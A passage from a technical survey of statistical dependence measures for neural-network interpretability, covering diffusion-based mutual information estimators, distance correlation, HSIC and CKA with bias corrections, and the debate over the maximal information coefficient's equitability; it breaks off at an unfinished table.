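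### Diffusion models and the 2026 benchmark

Some newer estimators, such as MINDE, use diffusion models. MINDE adds increasing amounts of noise to x and trains a network to predict the *score*, the direction in which the density of the noisy data rises fastest. The network predicts the score both with and without y as input. If y carries no information about x, the two predictions agree. Half their average squared difference, added up over all noise levels, gives the mutual information.

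In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) tested two nearest-neighbor estimators, three variational ones and two versions of MINDE, and found that no method performed best in every test. The tests used simulated distributions with known mutual information from 0 to 10 nats, and pairs of images that shared only a digit, an object class or a brightness level.

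Nearest-neighbor methods were the most accurate on variables with one to three dimensions and required the least computation. They did best with a very small k. For the Kraskov estimator on normally distributed data, the average error rose from 1.8 nats with k = 1 to 2.85 nats with k = 20. This is consistent with the advice to use a large k when testing independence, because most of the benchmark's true values were high, where bias is the main problem. Near independence there is little bias, and scatter matters more.

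Variational methods did well with small samples when the mutual information was low, and they handled many dimensions if another network had already extracted the relevant features. On 512-dimensional image features from a trained classifier, MINE and InfoNCE were within 0.05 nats of the true value. On the same data, the nearest-neighbor methods did not finish in the time allowed and MINDE was numerically unstable. On 16-dimensional features, the Kraskov estimator was within 0.01 nats. On raw 784-pixel digits, MINE's error was up to 0.4 nats, so finding the relevant features was much of the difficulty.

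MINDE was the most accurate estimator when mutual information was high and the data had many dimensions. On 64-dimensional normal data with 128 nats of mutual information, it estimated about 100, far more than a variational method could. But its estimate was only 50 when each variable was transformed to a uniform distribution, which left the mutual information unchanged. It also needed the most data and tended to overestimate when it had too little. In Abdelaleem and colleagues' 500-dimensional test, its two versions gave 131 and 412 bits when the true value was 4.

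Foresti and colleagues' comparison somewhat overstates the accuracy of every group of methods. For each distribution and true value, it uses each group's most accurate estimate, which nobody can identify without knowing the true value.

For rare concepts, the most relevant finding is about variance. Mutual information is an average over tokens of a log-ratio, and for some distributions a few tokens supply most of it. In our example, each of the 80 tokens where the unit is active and the concept is present contributes 5.6 bits, while each of the 9,820 tokens where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent contributes about 0.01. Even if we knew all the true probabilities, averaging these contributions over a random sample of 1,000 tokens would give 0.044 bits with a standard error of 0.016. With 10,000 tokens the standard error would be 0.005. Foresti and colleagues tested a distribution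 with such rare events and found that estimators tended to miss the highly variable part, so the high variance led to biased estimates.

### Checking an estimate on parts of the data

Since no estimator is reliable everywhere, it helps to have a way of noticing failure. Abdelaleem and colleagues propose a procedure based on the fact that bias usually depends on sample size:

1. Train a critic and track the estimate on both the training data and held-out data. Choose the point in training where the held-out estimate peaks, and record the training estimate at that point.
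2. Split the data into γ equal parts, for γ from 2 to 10, and repeat the first step on each part.
3. Increase the size of the critic's internal representation until the estimates stop rising.
4. Plot the estimates against γ. If the curve bends too much, leave out the largest values of γ and try again. If the fit is still not straight by the time only values up to 5 remain, report that the estimate is unreliable.
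5. Otherwise extend the straight line to γ = 0, which corresponds to infinite data, and report that value with a prediction interval.

Using the training estimate goes against normal machine learning practice. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the held-out estimate is too low on average, but that the held-out data are still useful for deciding when to stop training.

In a 500-dimensional test with 4 bits of shared information, the procedure gave an estimate of 4.1 ± 0.2 bits from 256 samples. That many samples were enough because the dependence involved only ten underlying dimensions. When the dependence involved all 500, 100,000 samples were not enough. On pairs of noisy images of the same digit, which share at most 3.3 bits, the procedure gave an estimate of 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs.

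The intervals don't cover every kind of error. In the 500-dimensional test, 16,384 samples gave 3.7 ± 0.1 bits, a narrower interval that misses the true value of 4. On a three-dimensional spiral-shaped distribution with a true value of 1.02 nats, a small critic gave 0.69 ± 0.04 and passed the straightness check, while a larger critic gave 0.99 ± 0.05. On another distribution, the estimate matched the true value of 1.02 nats but failed the check. A straight line shows that the estimate changes predictably with sample size, but the estimate will converge on the wrong value if the critic is too simple to capture the dependence. Abdelaleem and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Repeating the procedure with a larger critic is therefore as important as reporting the interval.

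The same idea can expose the bias from binning. Take the unrelated unit again, with 1,000 tokens, 10 positives and 100 bins, and split the data so that each part keeps its share of positives. The average estimate is 0.035 bits on the full sample, 0.045 on halves, 0.061 on fifths and 0.081 on tenths. The rise shows that much of the score depends on sample size, and the curve flattens instead of following a straight line. Extending the line through the first two points would still leave 0.025 bits for a unit with no information at all. (Shuffling the labels and recomputing the score measures this bias more directly.)

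Splitting the data also leaves few positives in each part when the concept is rare. If a dataset has only 10 positives, each tenth contains one, which is too few for any of these estimators. At a base rate of 1 percent, a researcher needs 100,000 labeled tokens to have 100 positives in each tenth.

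## Distance correlation and kernel measures

Distance correlation and the kernel measures HSIC and CKA compare pairs of tokens to measure whether tokens with similar activity also tend to have the same label. The activity can be a single number or a list of 4,000 numbers. These measures don't need the bins, neighbor counts or trained networks that researchers use to estimate mutual information.

### Distance correlation on four tokens

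Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and Testing Dependence by Correlation of Distances*, introduced distance correlation because Pearson's r can be zero for dependent variables, as it is for the tense direction and the concept "not in the present tense". Take one past-tense token (activity +2), one future-tense token (−2) and two present-tense ones (0), so that the labels are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The calculation has four steps:

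1. Write down the distance between every two tokens, once for activity and once for the label. If the activity is a list of numbers, use the ordinary straight-line distance.
2. *Double-center* both tables. From each entry, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, then add the average of the whole table.
3. Multiply the two centered tables entry by entry and average the products. The result is the squared *distance covariance*.
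4. Do the same with each table and itself, which gives two squared *distance variances*. Divide the squared distance covariance by the square root of their product, then take the square root of the result.

The activity distances change as follows when we center them:

| | Past | Future | Present | Present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 0 → −2.5 | 4 → 1.5 | 2 → 0.5 | 2 → 0.5 |
| Future | 4 → 1.5 | 0 → −2.5 | 2 → 0.5 | 2 → 0.5 |
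| Present | 2 → 0.5 | 2 → 0.5 | 0 → −0.5 | 0 → −0.5 |
| Present | 2 → 0.5 | 2 → 0.5 | 0 → −0.5 | 0 → −0.5 |

In the centered label table, entries are −0.5 for pairs with the same label and 0.5 for pairs with different labels. The products of matching entries in the activity and label tables add up to 4, so the squared distance covariance is 4/16 = 0.25. The squared distance variances are 1.25 for the activity and 0.25 for the label. Dividing 0.25 by √(1.25 × 0.25) gives 0.45, and the square root of that is the distance correlation, 0.67.

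Székely and colleagues prove that distance correlation lies between 0 and 1 and that, for variables with finite means, it is 0 only if they are independent. The proof uses characteristic functions, which are transforms that determine a distribution. Distance covariance is a weighted measure of the gap between the joint characteristic function and the product of the two separate ones, and that gap is zero everywhere only under independence. In a sample, distance correlation can be 1 only if one variable is a shifted, rotated and stretched copy of the other, as Móri and Székely's axioms allow, so the tense direction scores 0.67 although its activity determines the label. Distance correlation stays close to the absolute value of Pearson's r on straight-line trends. For two jointly normal variables, it is between 0.89 and 1 times that value.

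### What it measures with a 0/1 label

Let p be the concept's base rate and q = 1 − p. Let A₁ and A₀ be the component's activities on random tokens with and without the concept, respectively. A prime marks a second, independent draw. The average distance between the classes is b = E|A₁ − A₀|, and the average distances within them are w₁ = E|A₁ − A₁′| and w₀ = E|A₀ − A₀′|.

For activity X and label Y, the squared distance covariance of the full distribution is

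E[|X − X′| · |Y − Y′|] + E|X − X′| · E|Y − Y′| − 2E[d(X) · d(Y)],

where d is a token's average distance from all tokens. The three terms work out as follows:

- The labels of two random tokens differ with probability 2pq, and those tokens are b apart on average, so the first term is 2pq·b.
- The average activity distance is p²w₁ + q²w₀ + 2pq·b and the average label distance is 2pq. The second term is their product.
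- A token with the concept is on average p·w₁ + q·b from the others in activity and q in label. A token without it is q·w₀ + p·b away in activity and p in label. The third term is therefore 2pq(p·w₁ + q·w₀ + b).

Subtracting the third term from the other two cancels the first, and since p − p² and q − q² both equal pq, what remains is

dCov² = 2p²q² (2b − w₁ − w₀).

For the four tokens this is 2 × 1/16 × (4 − 2 − 0) = 0.25, as before.

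The expression in brackets is the *energy distance*, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013) note in *Equivalence of Distance-Based and RKHS-Based Statistics in Hypothesis Testing* that it is positive whenever the distributions differ. For a single unit, each class has a curve showing the share of its tokens at or below each activation level. The energy distance is twice the area under the squared gap between the two curves. *Universally Consistent K-Sample Tests via Dependence Measures* (2019) shows that the equivalence extends to labels with more than two values if all the groups are the same size.

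The label's own squared distance variance is 4p²q², so after rescaling

dCor² = pq × energy distance / distance variance of the activity.

The factor pq shrinks with the base rate, as it does in Pearson's r. Suppose a unit's activity is spread evenly over its range and the concept occurs exactly within one part of that range:

| Where the concept occurs | Absolute Pearson's r | Distance correlation |
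|---|---|---|
| Top 50% of activations | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Top 1% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Middle 50% | 0 | 0.44 |
| Middle 1% | 0 | 0.09 |

The activity determines the label in all four rows, and Chatterjee's ξ would be 1 in each. Distance correlation detects the middle-range responses that Pearson misses, but gives them half the score of an equally perfect response at the top of the range. Ranking by distance correlation will therefore still favor units whose activity rises with the concept, and it will favor common concepts over rare ones.

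When the activity is also binary, the energy distance is 2(s − f)², where s is the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. The other terms cancel, so the distance correlation equals the absolute value of Pearson's r, as Székely and colleagues note. Both are 0.63 for our example unit, so the extra computation adds no information.

Distance correlation can differ from r when a unit's activity is graded. Version A of the unit, with the strong activations on tokens containing the concept, has a distance correlation of 0.89, the same as its r. Version B, with the strong activations on the false alarms, has a distance correlation of 0.20 and an r of 0.04. This is an improvement over r, but distance correlation still scores version B well below version A, while mutual information gives both the same score. Distance correlation depends on how far apart the activation levels are, and in version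 B the activations on the concept's tokens are only 0.5 away from zero.

Computing every pairwise distance takes time proportional to the square of the sample size (*Fast Computing for Distance Covariance*, 2014), and 10,000 tokens make about 50 million pairs. For a single unit, sorting the activations avoids this, because running totals then give each token's summed distance to all the others. So the 89 seconds in Chatterjee's timing is no reason to rule out distance correlation for screening units. This method doesn't work for a whole layer, because its activation vectors have no such ordering.

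### HSIC, CKA and the choice of kernel

A *kernel* is a function that gives the similarity of two inputs, in place of their distance. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or *HSIC*, follows the first three steps above with two tables of similarities. *Centered kernel alignment*, or *CKA*, rescales it:

CKA = HSIC(activity, label) / √(HSIC(activity, activity) × HSIC(label, label)).

CKA omits the final square root, so it is comparable to r², not r. (Researchers also use HSIC to flag hallucinations and as a quantity to minimize when removing a concept.)

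The most common choice is the linear kernel, which multiplies a unit's activations on two inputs. For a layer, it multiplies the activations neuron by neuron and adds the products. For one unit and a 0/1 label, linear HSIC is the squared covariance and linear CKA is r². For a layer, linear CKA is zero whenever the average activity is the same with and without the concept. Linear CKA is therefore not a dependence measure in Rényi's sense, even though it is a special case of one.

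Da Veiga (2013), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Dependence Measures*, lists kernels for which a zero HSIC does imply independence. The best known is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / 2σ²),

where σ is the *bandwidth*. Two activations much closer together than σ have a similarity near 1, and two much further apart have a similarity near 0.

The choice of label kernel hardly matters if the label has two values. Centering turns every kernel on two values into the same table up to a constant factor, and CKA divides that factor out. If the unit's activity also has two values, on and off, CKA equals r² for any choice of kernels and bandwidth, which is 0.39 for our unit. For a concept with many values, such as days of the week, the label kernel matters because it determines whether Monday counts as closer to Tuesday than to Friday.

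For graded activity, the bandwidth can change the result completely:

| Score | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, bandwidth far above 10 | 0.80 | 0.001 |
| Squared distance correlation | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| CKA, bandwidth far below 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a very wide bandwidth, the Gaussian kernel behaves like a linear one and CKA approaches r². With a very narrow one, activations of 0, 0.5 and 10 are all equally dissimilar, so swapping 0.5 and 10 doesn't change CKA. If the activity is continuous, though, a narrow enough bandwidth makes every token similar only to itself, which is like putting each token in its own bin. The uncorrected CKA of every unit with every concept is then 1/√(n − 1), or 0.01 on 10,000 tokens.

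Researchers usually set the bandwidth to the median distance between tokens, but this fails on sparse units. Our example unit is inactive on 98.4 percent of tokens, so in 97 percent of pairs both tokens have an activation of zero. The median distance is therefore zero, which leaves the kernel undefined. Researchers have to choose the bandwidth another way, for example from the active tokens alone, and should report their choice.

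### Distance covariance as a case of HSIC

Statisticians developed the distance measures and machine learning researchers the kernel ones, and for some years the connection between them was an open question. Sejdinovic and colleagues settled it. Every kernel k defines a distance,

ρ(x, x′) = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′),

and the squared distance covariance computed with such distances is exactly four times the HSIC computed with the kernels. The proof is short. The first two terms of ρ each depend on only one token, so double centering removes them. What is left is −2k for the activity and −2k for the label, and the two factors of −2 multiply to 4.

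Ordinary distance covariance corresponds to the kernel k(x, x′) = ½(|x| + |x′| − |x − x′|), so squared distance correlation is CKA with this kernel. Conversely, HSIC with a Gaussian kernel is a distance covariance whose distance levels off once two tokens are more than a few bandwidths apart.

Choosing between the two families therefore means choosing which distances should count. Székely and colleagues had already generalized distance correlation by raising distances to a power between 0 and 2. At a power of 2, for two single-number variables, the score equals the absolute value of r and no longer detects U-shaped or middle-range responses. Sejdinovic and colleagues found that lower powers act like narrower bandwidths and better detect fine-grained differences.

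Some of their experiments tested whether two samples came from the same distribution, which is the same problem as testing whether a unit depends on a 0/1 label. Distances and a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth did about equally well when the means differed. When only the variances differed, as with the tense direction, the Gaussian kernel was much better. On a bell curve with a fine ripple added, ordinary distances and the Gaussian kernel both did poorly with the finest ripples, while distances raised to the power of 1/3 gave almost no errors. When two variables were related by a rapidly oscillating pattern, ordinary distances beat the Gaussian kernel because the median bandwidth was much wider than the oscillations. A zero from any of these measures in a finite sample therefore means only that the sample showed no dependence at the scales that measure is sensitive to.

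Da Veiga tested these measures on a standard function, sin(X₁) + 5 sin²(X₂) + 0.1 X₃⁴ sin(X₁), in which X₃ changes the spread of the output but not its average. A conventional index based on averages was negligible for X₃, but distance correlation and HSIC both detected its effect with 200 samples. When the output was reduced to a 0/1 label for whether it exceeded 10, X₃ was the most important of the three inputs by HSIC. The function has only three inputs and no noise, so this result is weak evidence about detecting faint dependence in a network.

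### Groups of units

Distance and kernel measures can also score several units together. Suppose two on-or-off units are each active on half the tokens, independently of each other, and a concept is present when exactly one of them is active. Each unit alone is independent of the concept, so every single-unit measure gives zero. A linear probe on the pair also fails, because the average activity of each unit is the same with and without the concept. But the distance correlation between the pair and the concept is 0.53.

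For a whole layer, the score depends on how much of the layer's variation the concept accounts for, not on how well one could infer the concept from it. Suppose 4,000 directions vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and a concept present on half the tokens shifts the average along one of them by 3. A probe that uses this direction has an AUC of 0.98. Linear CKA between the layer and the label is

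pq × 3² / √(sum of the squared variances) = 2.25 / 63.3 = 0.036.

At a base rate of 1 percent, CKA is 0.0014. A linear probe can therefore decode a concept almost without error even when CKA is low, so a low CKA should not count as evidence that a layer lacks the concept.

### Why uncorrected scores rise with dimension

The estimates described so far are biased upward because both tables include each token's comparison with itself, and those diagonal entries match whether or not activity and label are related. If a unit's activity is evenly spread and unrelated to the concept, its squared distance correlation averages about 1.6/n. With 100 tokens, its distance correlation is typically around 0.12.

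The four tokens from the beginning are an extreme case, because all three ways of dividing them into two pairs give a distance correlation of 0.67. That is the true value if each token stands for a quarter of a large text, but it is no evidence of dependence if the four tokens are a sample.

More dimensions make this worse. In a layer with thousands of independently varying neurons, any two different tokens are about equally far apart, so the centered table consists mostly of its diagonal. The tables for two such layers then look alike even if the layers have nothing to do with each other. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite an approximation for the linear CKA of unrelated random data with N inputs and P₁ and P₂ features. It simplifies to

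1 / √((1 + (N + 1)/P₁) × (1 + (N + 1)/P₂)).

For layers of 4,000 neurons, this gives:

| Tokens | Two unrelated layers | One layer and an unrelated concept |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.028 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.0006 |

The values in the last column are small, but so are the true values. At a base rate of 50 percent, the concept with an AUC of 0.98 has a true CKA of 0.036, and an unrelated concept would score nearly as high on 1,000 tokens. If the first concept's base rate were 1 percent, most of its uncorrected score would be bias even with 10,000 tokens.

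The correction sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the centering to match. For a table a with zeros on its diagonal, each off-diagonal entry becomes

aᵢⱼ − (sum of row i)/(n − 2) − (sum of column j)/(n − 2) + (sum of the table)/((n − 1)(n − 2)).

Multiplying the two tables entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing by n(n − 3) then gives an unbiased estimate of HSIC. If the tables contain distances instead of similarities, the same calculation gives an unbiased estimate of squared distance covariance. For the four tokens, the estimate is exactly zero. Corrected CKA is still slightly biased because it divides the HSIC estimate by two other estimates. It can also be negative, and a small negative value means that the sample shows no dependence.

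Murphy and colleagues showed in 2024 how much the correction matters. Neuroscientists were using CKA to compare brain recordings with image networks, often without mentioning a correction, although one had been available since 2019. Murphy and colleagues compared two networks with brain scans of people looking at 720 images and with magnetic recordings for 1,854 images. They then shuffled the brain data so that responses no longer matched their images. Uncorrected CKA fell slightly for the scans and not at all for the magnetic recordings. It also rose from layer to layer in both networks, with or without shuffling, and a reader could easily have mistaken this rise for a finding about the later layers. Corrected CKA was zero on the shuffled data. On the unshuffled data, it was slightly positive for the scans and still about zero for the magnetic recordings.

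Noise can raise the uncorrected score too. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, compared a language model's activity for 1,024 captions with an image model's representations of the pictures they described. Adding random noise to the language model's averaged activity increased uncorrected CKA, because the noise spread the tokens out in every direction and made the diagonal more dominant. Corrected CKA fell with noise when captions and pictures were correctly paired, and did not change when the pairs were shuffled. A researcher who used uncorrected CKA to find the layer that best represents something could therefore choose the noisiest one.

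When testing for independence, shuffling the labels is an alternative to the bias correction because the shuffled scores have the same bias as the real one. In Székely and colleagues' simulations with five-dimensional variables, a shuffling test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 10 percent had an actual rate between 9.6 and 10.7 percent. The rate for a classical test that assumes normal data reached 31 percent on very heavy-tailed variables. Székely and colleagues also proposed a fixed cutoff that needs no shuffling. It is exact when both variables are binary, but otherwise it can be far too strict. In one of Sejdinovic and colleagues' experiments, it gave false alarms 0.02 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, and it detected no dependence on a benchmark of uncorrelated but dependent variables.

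### Recording only some of the neurons

Correcting for the number of inputs leaves a different bias, this time downward, when a researcher records only a sample of the neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that the usual corrected CKA is then too low by a factor of about

1 / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁) × (1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂)).

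Q is the number of recorded neurons in each population and γ is the population's *intrinsic dimension*, roughly the number of directions that share the variation. Recording 200 neurons from each of two perfectly matched populations with γ = 300 gives an average estimate of about 0.40 instead of 1. The bias comes from the denominator, which compares each population with itself and so pairs every neuron with itself.

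Chun and colleagues' estimator removes those pairs as well. In their simulations, it recovered the true value even with few neurons. Brain researchers need this correction because they can never record every cell. Researchers studying an artificial network can usually record the whole layer, so the problem arises mainly when they sample neurons to save memory. A concept label counts as a single feature and adds no such bias, but scoring it against 100 randomly chosen neurons from a layer with an intrinsic dimension of 300 would still halve its CKA.

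### Loss of power in high dimensions

Unbiased estimates can still miss a dependence. If a layer contains the tense direction and 4,000 other directions that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two tokens is about 8,000, and tense contributes only 0, 4 or 16 of it. Over such a narrow range, distance rises almost linearly with squared distance. Squared distances only reveal differences in averages, but whether a token is in the present tense changes only the spread of values along the tense direction. The distance correlation with "not in the present tense" therefore drops from 0.67 for the tense direction alone to about 0.002 for the whole layer.

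With n tokens, the corrected squared score of an unrelated concept varies by chance around zero with a standard deviation of about 1.4/n. Raising the tense concept's score three standard deviations above zero would therefore take around 700,000 tokens, while the concept that shifts the average by 3 needs only about 120 at a base rate of 50 percent. In high dimensions, distance correlation thus behaves much like linear CKA, and its ability to detect other kinds of dependence is only theoretical. A Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth has the same problem because its similarities are also nearly linear over a narrow range of distances.

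Sejdinovic and colleagues observed this loss when they compared samples that differed only in the variance of one dimension. The Gaussian kernel's advantage over distances shrank as they added dimensions, until both did poorly. The measures should work better on real layers than in the example because real layers' variation is usually concentrated in fewer directions. Even so, it makes sense to apply these measures to single units or small groups, or to reduce the number of dimensions first.

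Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, took the second route to look for concepts in language models that do not correspond to a single direction. They used a nonlinear method to compress each layer's activity on 100,000 tokens to 50 dimensions, and treated dense clusters of tokens as concepts. To compare two layers, they measured whether pairs of tokens that shared a cluster in one layer also shared one in the other, with CKA as a baseline.

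Linear CKA was close to its maximum for most pairs of layers in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which hid nearly all the differences between layers 6 and 36. A Gaussian kernel reduced this effect. The team also measured how far each layer's score with its best-matching neighbor exceeded its scores with other layers. Averaged over nine models, the gap was 1.3 standard deviations for linear CKA, 1.7 for Gaussian CKA and 2.5 for the cluster-based score. However, a linear baseline built on principal components reached 1.9, so nonlinearity can't fully explain the larger gaps.

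Scores that separate layers sharply also do better on this check, even if they don't measure concepts accurately, and in the median case the clustering left more than half of the tokens unassigned. Specht and colleagues compared layers with each other rather than with concept labels, so their results don't show how well a Gaussian kernel would detect a particular labeled concept in a layer. The results are still a reason not to treat a high linear CKA as proof that two layers represent the same concepts.

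## The dispute over equitability

Distance correlation scores a perfect response in the middle of a unit's range only half as high as a perfect response at the top. The difference hardly matters when testing one unit. But a researcher who scores 10,000 units and looks at the best 20 is assuming that equal scores mean equally strong relationships. Otherwise, noisy units with one kind of response can rank above cleaner units with another.

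A dependence measure is *equitable* if it gives equal scores to equally noisy relationships of different shapes. Between 2011 and 2015, statisticians and biologists argued about how to define equitability and whether any measure has it. They mostly discussed pairs of graded variables, so here x is a graded concept, such as how positive a text is, and y is a unit's activity. If y is a function f(x) plus noise, then R² is the squared correlation between y and f(x). When the noise averages zero at every x, R² is the share of the activity's variance that the concept accounts for.

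### The maximal information coefficient

Reshef and colleagues started the dispute with *Detecting Novel Associations in Large Data Sets* (2011), which proposed the *maximal information coefficient*, or MIC. The computation starts from a scatter plot of the n pairs (x, y):

1. Choose a number of columns k and a number of rows ℓ, and draw a grid of that size over the plot.
2. Move the grid lines to wherever they give the highest mutual information between column and row. Call this maximum I*(k, ℓ).
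3. Divide it by log₂ min(k, ℓ), the most that a grid of this size could give.
4. Repeat for every grid with fewer than B(n) cells, and keep the highest result.

In one line,

MIC = max over kℓ < B(n) of I*(k, ℓ) / log₂ min(k, ℓ).

The score lies between 0 and 1. The default limit on grid size is B(n) = n^0.6 cells, or about 250 for 10,000 tokens. Without a limit, a grid with two columns and a separate row for every point would give any data a score of 1.

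*Equitability Analysis of the Maximal Information Coefficient, with Comparisons* (Reshef, Reshef and colleagues, 2013) shows why the steps matter by removing them one at a time. Without the division, a wave that fits best into two rows cannot score above 1 bit, while a straight line can be divided into many rows and columns and score higher. Without the search for the best grid lines, waves of varying length score too low because equally full columns cut across them.

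The 2011 paper reported that for functional relationships, MIC roughly equals R². The evidence was simulated data.

### An objection about power

In *Comment on "Detecting Novel Associations In Large Data Sets"*, Simon and Tibshirani (2014) compared MIC with Pearson's r and distance correlation. They simulated eight kinds of relationship with increasing noise and estimated each test's power from 500 simulations. MIC had less power than distance correlation on every relationship except a rapidly oscillating sine wave, and less power than Pearson's r on straight lines. They concluded that equitability is not very useful in a measure with low power, and that MIC would produce too many false positives in large searches.

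As Reshef and colleagues replied, a correctly set cutoff keeps the false-alarm rate fixed, so a test with low power mainly misses weak relationships. But if a search finds fewer real relationships and the same number of false ones, a larger share of its findings will be false.

According to *The Generalized Mean Information Coefficient* (2013), Reshef's group also replied that MIC's main contribution was equitability, even if it meant lower statistical power. So it became important to know whether MIC was equitable.

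### The impossibility proof

The 2011 paper had described equitability only in words. Kinney and Atwal (2013), in *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient*, turned the description into a definition. A measure D is *R²-equitable* if, with unlimited data,

D[x; y] = g(R²[f(x); y]) whenever y = f(x) + η.

Here g is a function that doesn't depend on f, and the noise η may depend on x only through f(x). If a measure met this definition, one could infer the noise level from its score without knowing the shape of the relationship.

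They then proved that only a constant measure can meet it:

1. Take y = x + η. By the definition, D[x; y] = g(R²[x; y]).
2. Take any invertible function h and write the same y as h(x) + μ, where μ is whatever is left over. Since h(x) determines x, μ depends on x only through h(x), so it counts as noise. Therefore D[x; y] = g(R²[h(x); y]) as well.
3. D[x; y] is a single number, but R²[h(x); y] changes with h. So g has to give the same value for different noise levels, which means it is constant.

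For example, let x be spread evenly from −1 to 1 and let y = x. With f(x) = x, R² is 1. But we can also write y as x³ plus the "noise" x − x³. With f(x) = x³, R² is the squared correlation between x³ and y, which is 0.84. An R²-equitable measure would have to treat R² values of 1 and 0.84 as the same noise level.

### A definition based on data processing

Kinney and Atwal proposed a different requirement. A measure is *self-equitable* if

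D[x; y] = D[f(x); y]

whenever y depends on x only through f(x). Any measure that satisfies the data-processing inequality has this property. Computing f(x) from x is processing, so D[f(x); y] can't exceed D[x; y]. And because x affects y only through f(x), D[x; y] can't exceed D[f(x); y] either. Mutual information is therefore self-equitable.

The maximal information coefficient (MIC) is not equitable, and it can also stay the same when noise is added. Suppose x is uniformly distributed and y equals x, and we then add noise to y until we can tell from it only which half of its range x is in. The mutual information falls from infinity to 1 bit, but MIC stays at 1.

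Kinney and Atwal also reran the simulations, which had originally used 250 to 1,000 points and a nearest-neighbor estimate of mutual information based on six neighbors. With 5,000 points and one neighbor, mutual information closely followed R², while MIC depended on whether the function rose steadily or oscillated, at least for R² below about 0.5.

### Intervals instead of equality

Reshef, Reshef and colleagues (2015), in *Theoretical Foundations of Equitability and the Maximal Information Coefficient*, accepted the proof but identified two limits. First, the proof allows noise that does not average zero. In the example above, the noise is x − x³, a fixed curve that most people would not call noise. If the noise has to average zero at every x, only one function f fits the data and step 2 fails. Second, the proof rules out only perfect equitability, and the group said it had only ever claimed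 approximate equitability.

Their definition of the approximate kind begins with two choices: a set of standard relationships, such as noisy lines, parabolas and waves, and a property that measures their strength, such as R². It then uses two intervals:

- The *reliable interval* at strength s is the smallest range that contains the central 90 percent of scores, at a given sample size, for every standard relationship of strength s.
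- The *interpretable interval* at score t is the smallest range that contains every strength whose reliable interval includes t.

If the longest interpretable interval has length d, the measure is 1/d-equitable. A d of 0.2 means that two relationships likely to produce the same score differ in R² by at most 0.2. A d of 1 means that for at least one score, R² could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Under mild assumptions, 1/d-equitability is equivalent to good power to tell apart any two strengths that differ by more than d. Ordinary power against independence is the special case in which one of the strengths is zero.

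A measure's equitability depends on the set of relationships considered. If all pairs are jointly normal, distance correlation is a fixed function of the absolute value of r, so it is perfectly equitable with unlimited data. If the set also contains wave-shaped relationships, its equitability is very poor.

### How sample size and noise change the ranking

*An Empirical Study of Leading Measures of Dependence* (Reshef, Reshef and colleagues, 2015) applied this definition to 16 to 21 functions. The study tested twelve models, which combined four ways of spacing the points with noise in x, in y or in both, and used 250, 500 and 5,000 points for each. For every function, it drew 500 samples at each of 41 values of R². It computed MIC with MICe, a newer estimator from *Measuring dependence powerfully and equitably* (2015).

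The table gives the length of the longest interpretable interval, so lower is better. The first two result columns are for noise in y only, with points evenly spaced along the curve. The other columns give the worst result over all twelve models.

| Points | MICe, noise in y | Mutual information, noise in y | MICe, worst model | Mutual information, worst model | Distance correlation, worst model |
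|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

MICe was the most equitable measure in 32 of the 36 settings. Mutual information was the most equitable in the other four, all of which had 5,000 points and noise only in y. Kinney and Atwal had tested one of those four, so the two groups' simulations don't contradict each other. Pearson's r and HSIC had intervals of length 1 throughout.

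Interpretability researchers usually have more than 5,000 tokens, which favors mutual information. But if people or a model grade how strongly a concept is present, their errors add noise to x, and more data may not help. In the 2013 simulations with noise in both variables, mutual information scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, differed by up to 0.65 between relationships with the same R². Reshef and colleagues saw the same behavior with 20,000 points. Even MICe's best worst-case figure, 0.39, is a wide margin for a ranking.

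### Power and equitability pull apart

The empirical study also repeated Simon and Tibshirani's power comparison with 500 points, choosing the best settings for each measure. Averaged over noise levels, the top two of the twelve measures were S^DDP and the *total information coefficient*, which sums the scores of many grids instead of keeping the highest. Distance correlation came third, and MIC with its original settings came last, behind Pearson's r.

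A second summary of power, the lowest R² that a test detects half the time, reversed much of this ranking. MICe came second and distance correlation tenth. But when Reshef and colleagues left out the rapidly oscillating wave and a circle, distance correlation returned to third place and MICe fell to fifth. A unit's activity seems unlikely to rise and fall eight times as a text becomes more positive, so the ranking without these two shapes is the better guide for interpretability.

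The same study found that no single setting of MICe is best for both equitability and power. With 500 points, it was most equitable when it could use grids of up to about 144 cells, but its average power was highest with a limit of about 9. Fine grids can separate a strong relationship from a slightly stronger one, but they also produce more apparent patterns in pure noise. *Understanding the Performance of Deep Computer Vision Models* uses MIC at its default limit and tests significance by shuffling. The test is valid, but the empirical study found that this limit gives poor power.

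Speed also matters when there are thousands of units. On 10,000 data points, the original MIC algorithm took 66 seconds, MICe 0.7 seconds and the nearest-neighbor estimate of mutual information 0.09 seconds. Scoring 10,000 units against one concept would take about a week with the original MIC algorithm and 15 minutes with the nearest-neighbor estimate.

### A unit that rises and a unit that switches

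Suppose a graded concept x is spread evenly from 0 to 1. One unit's activity rises in a straight line with x. Another unit switches from a low level to a high one when x passes 0.5. Both have normally distributed noise, set so that R² is the same. With unlimited data, the scores are:

| Score | Line, R² = 0.5 | Switch, R² = 0.5 | Line, R² = 0.9 | Switch, R² = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
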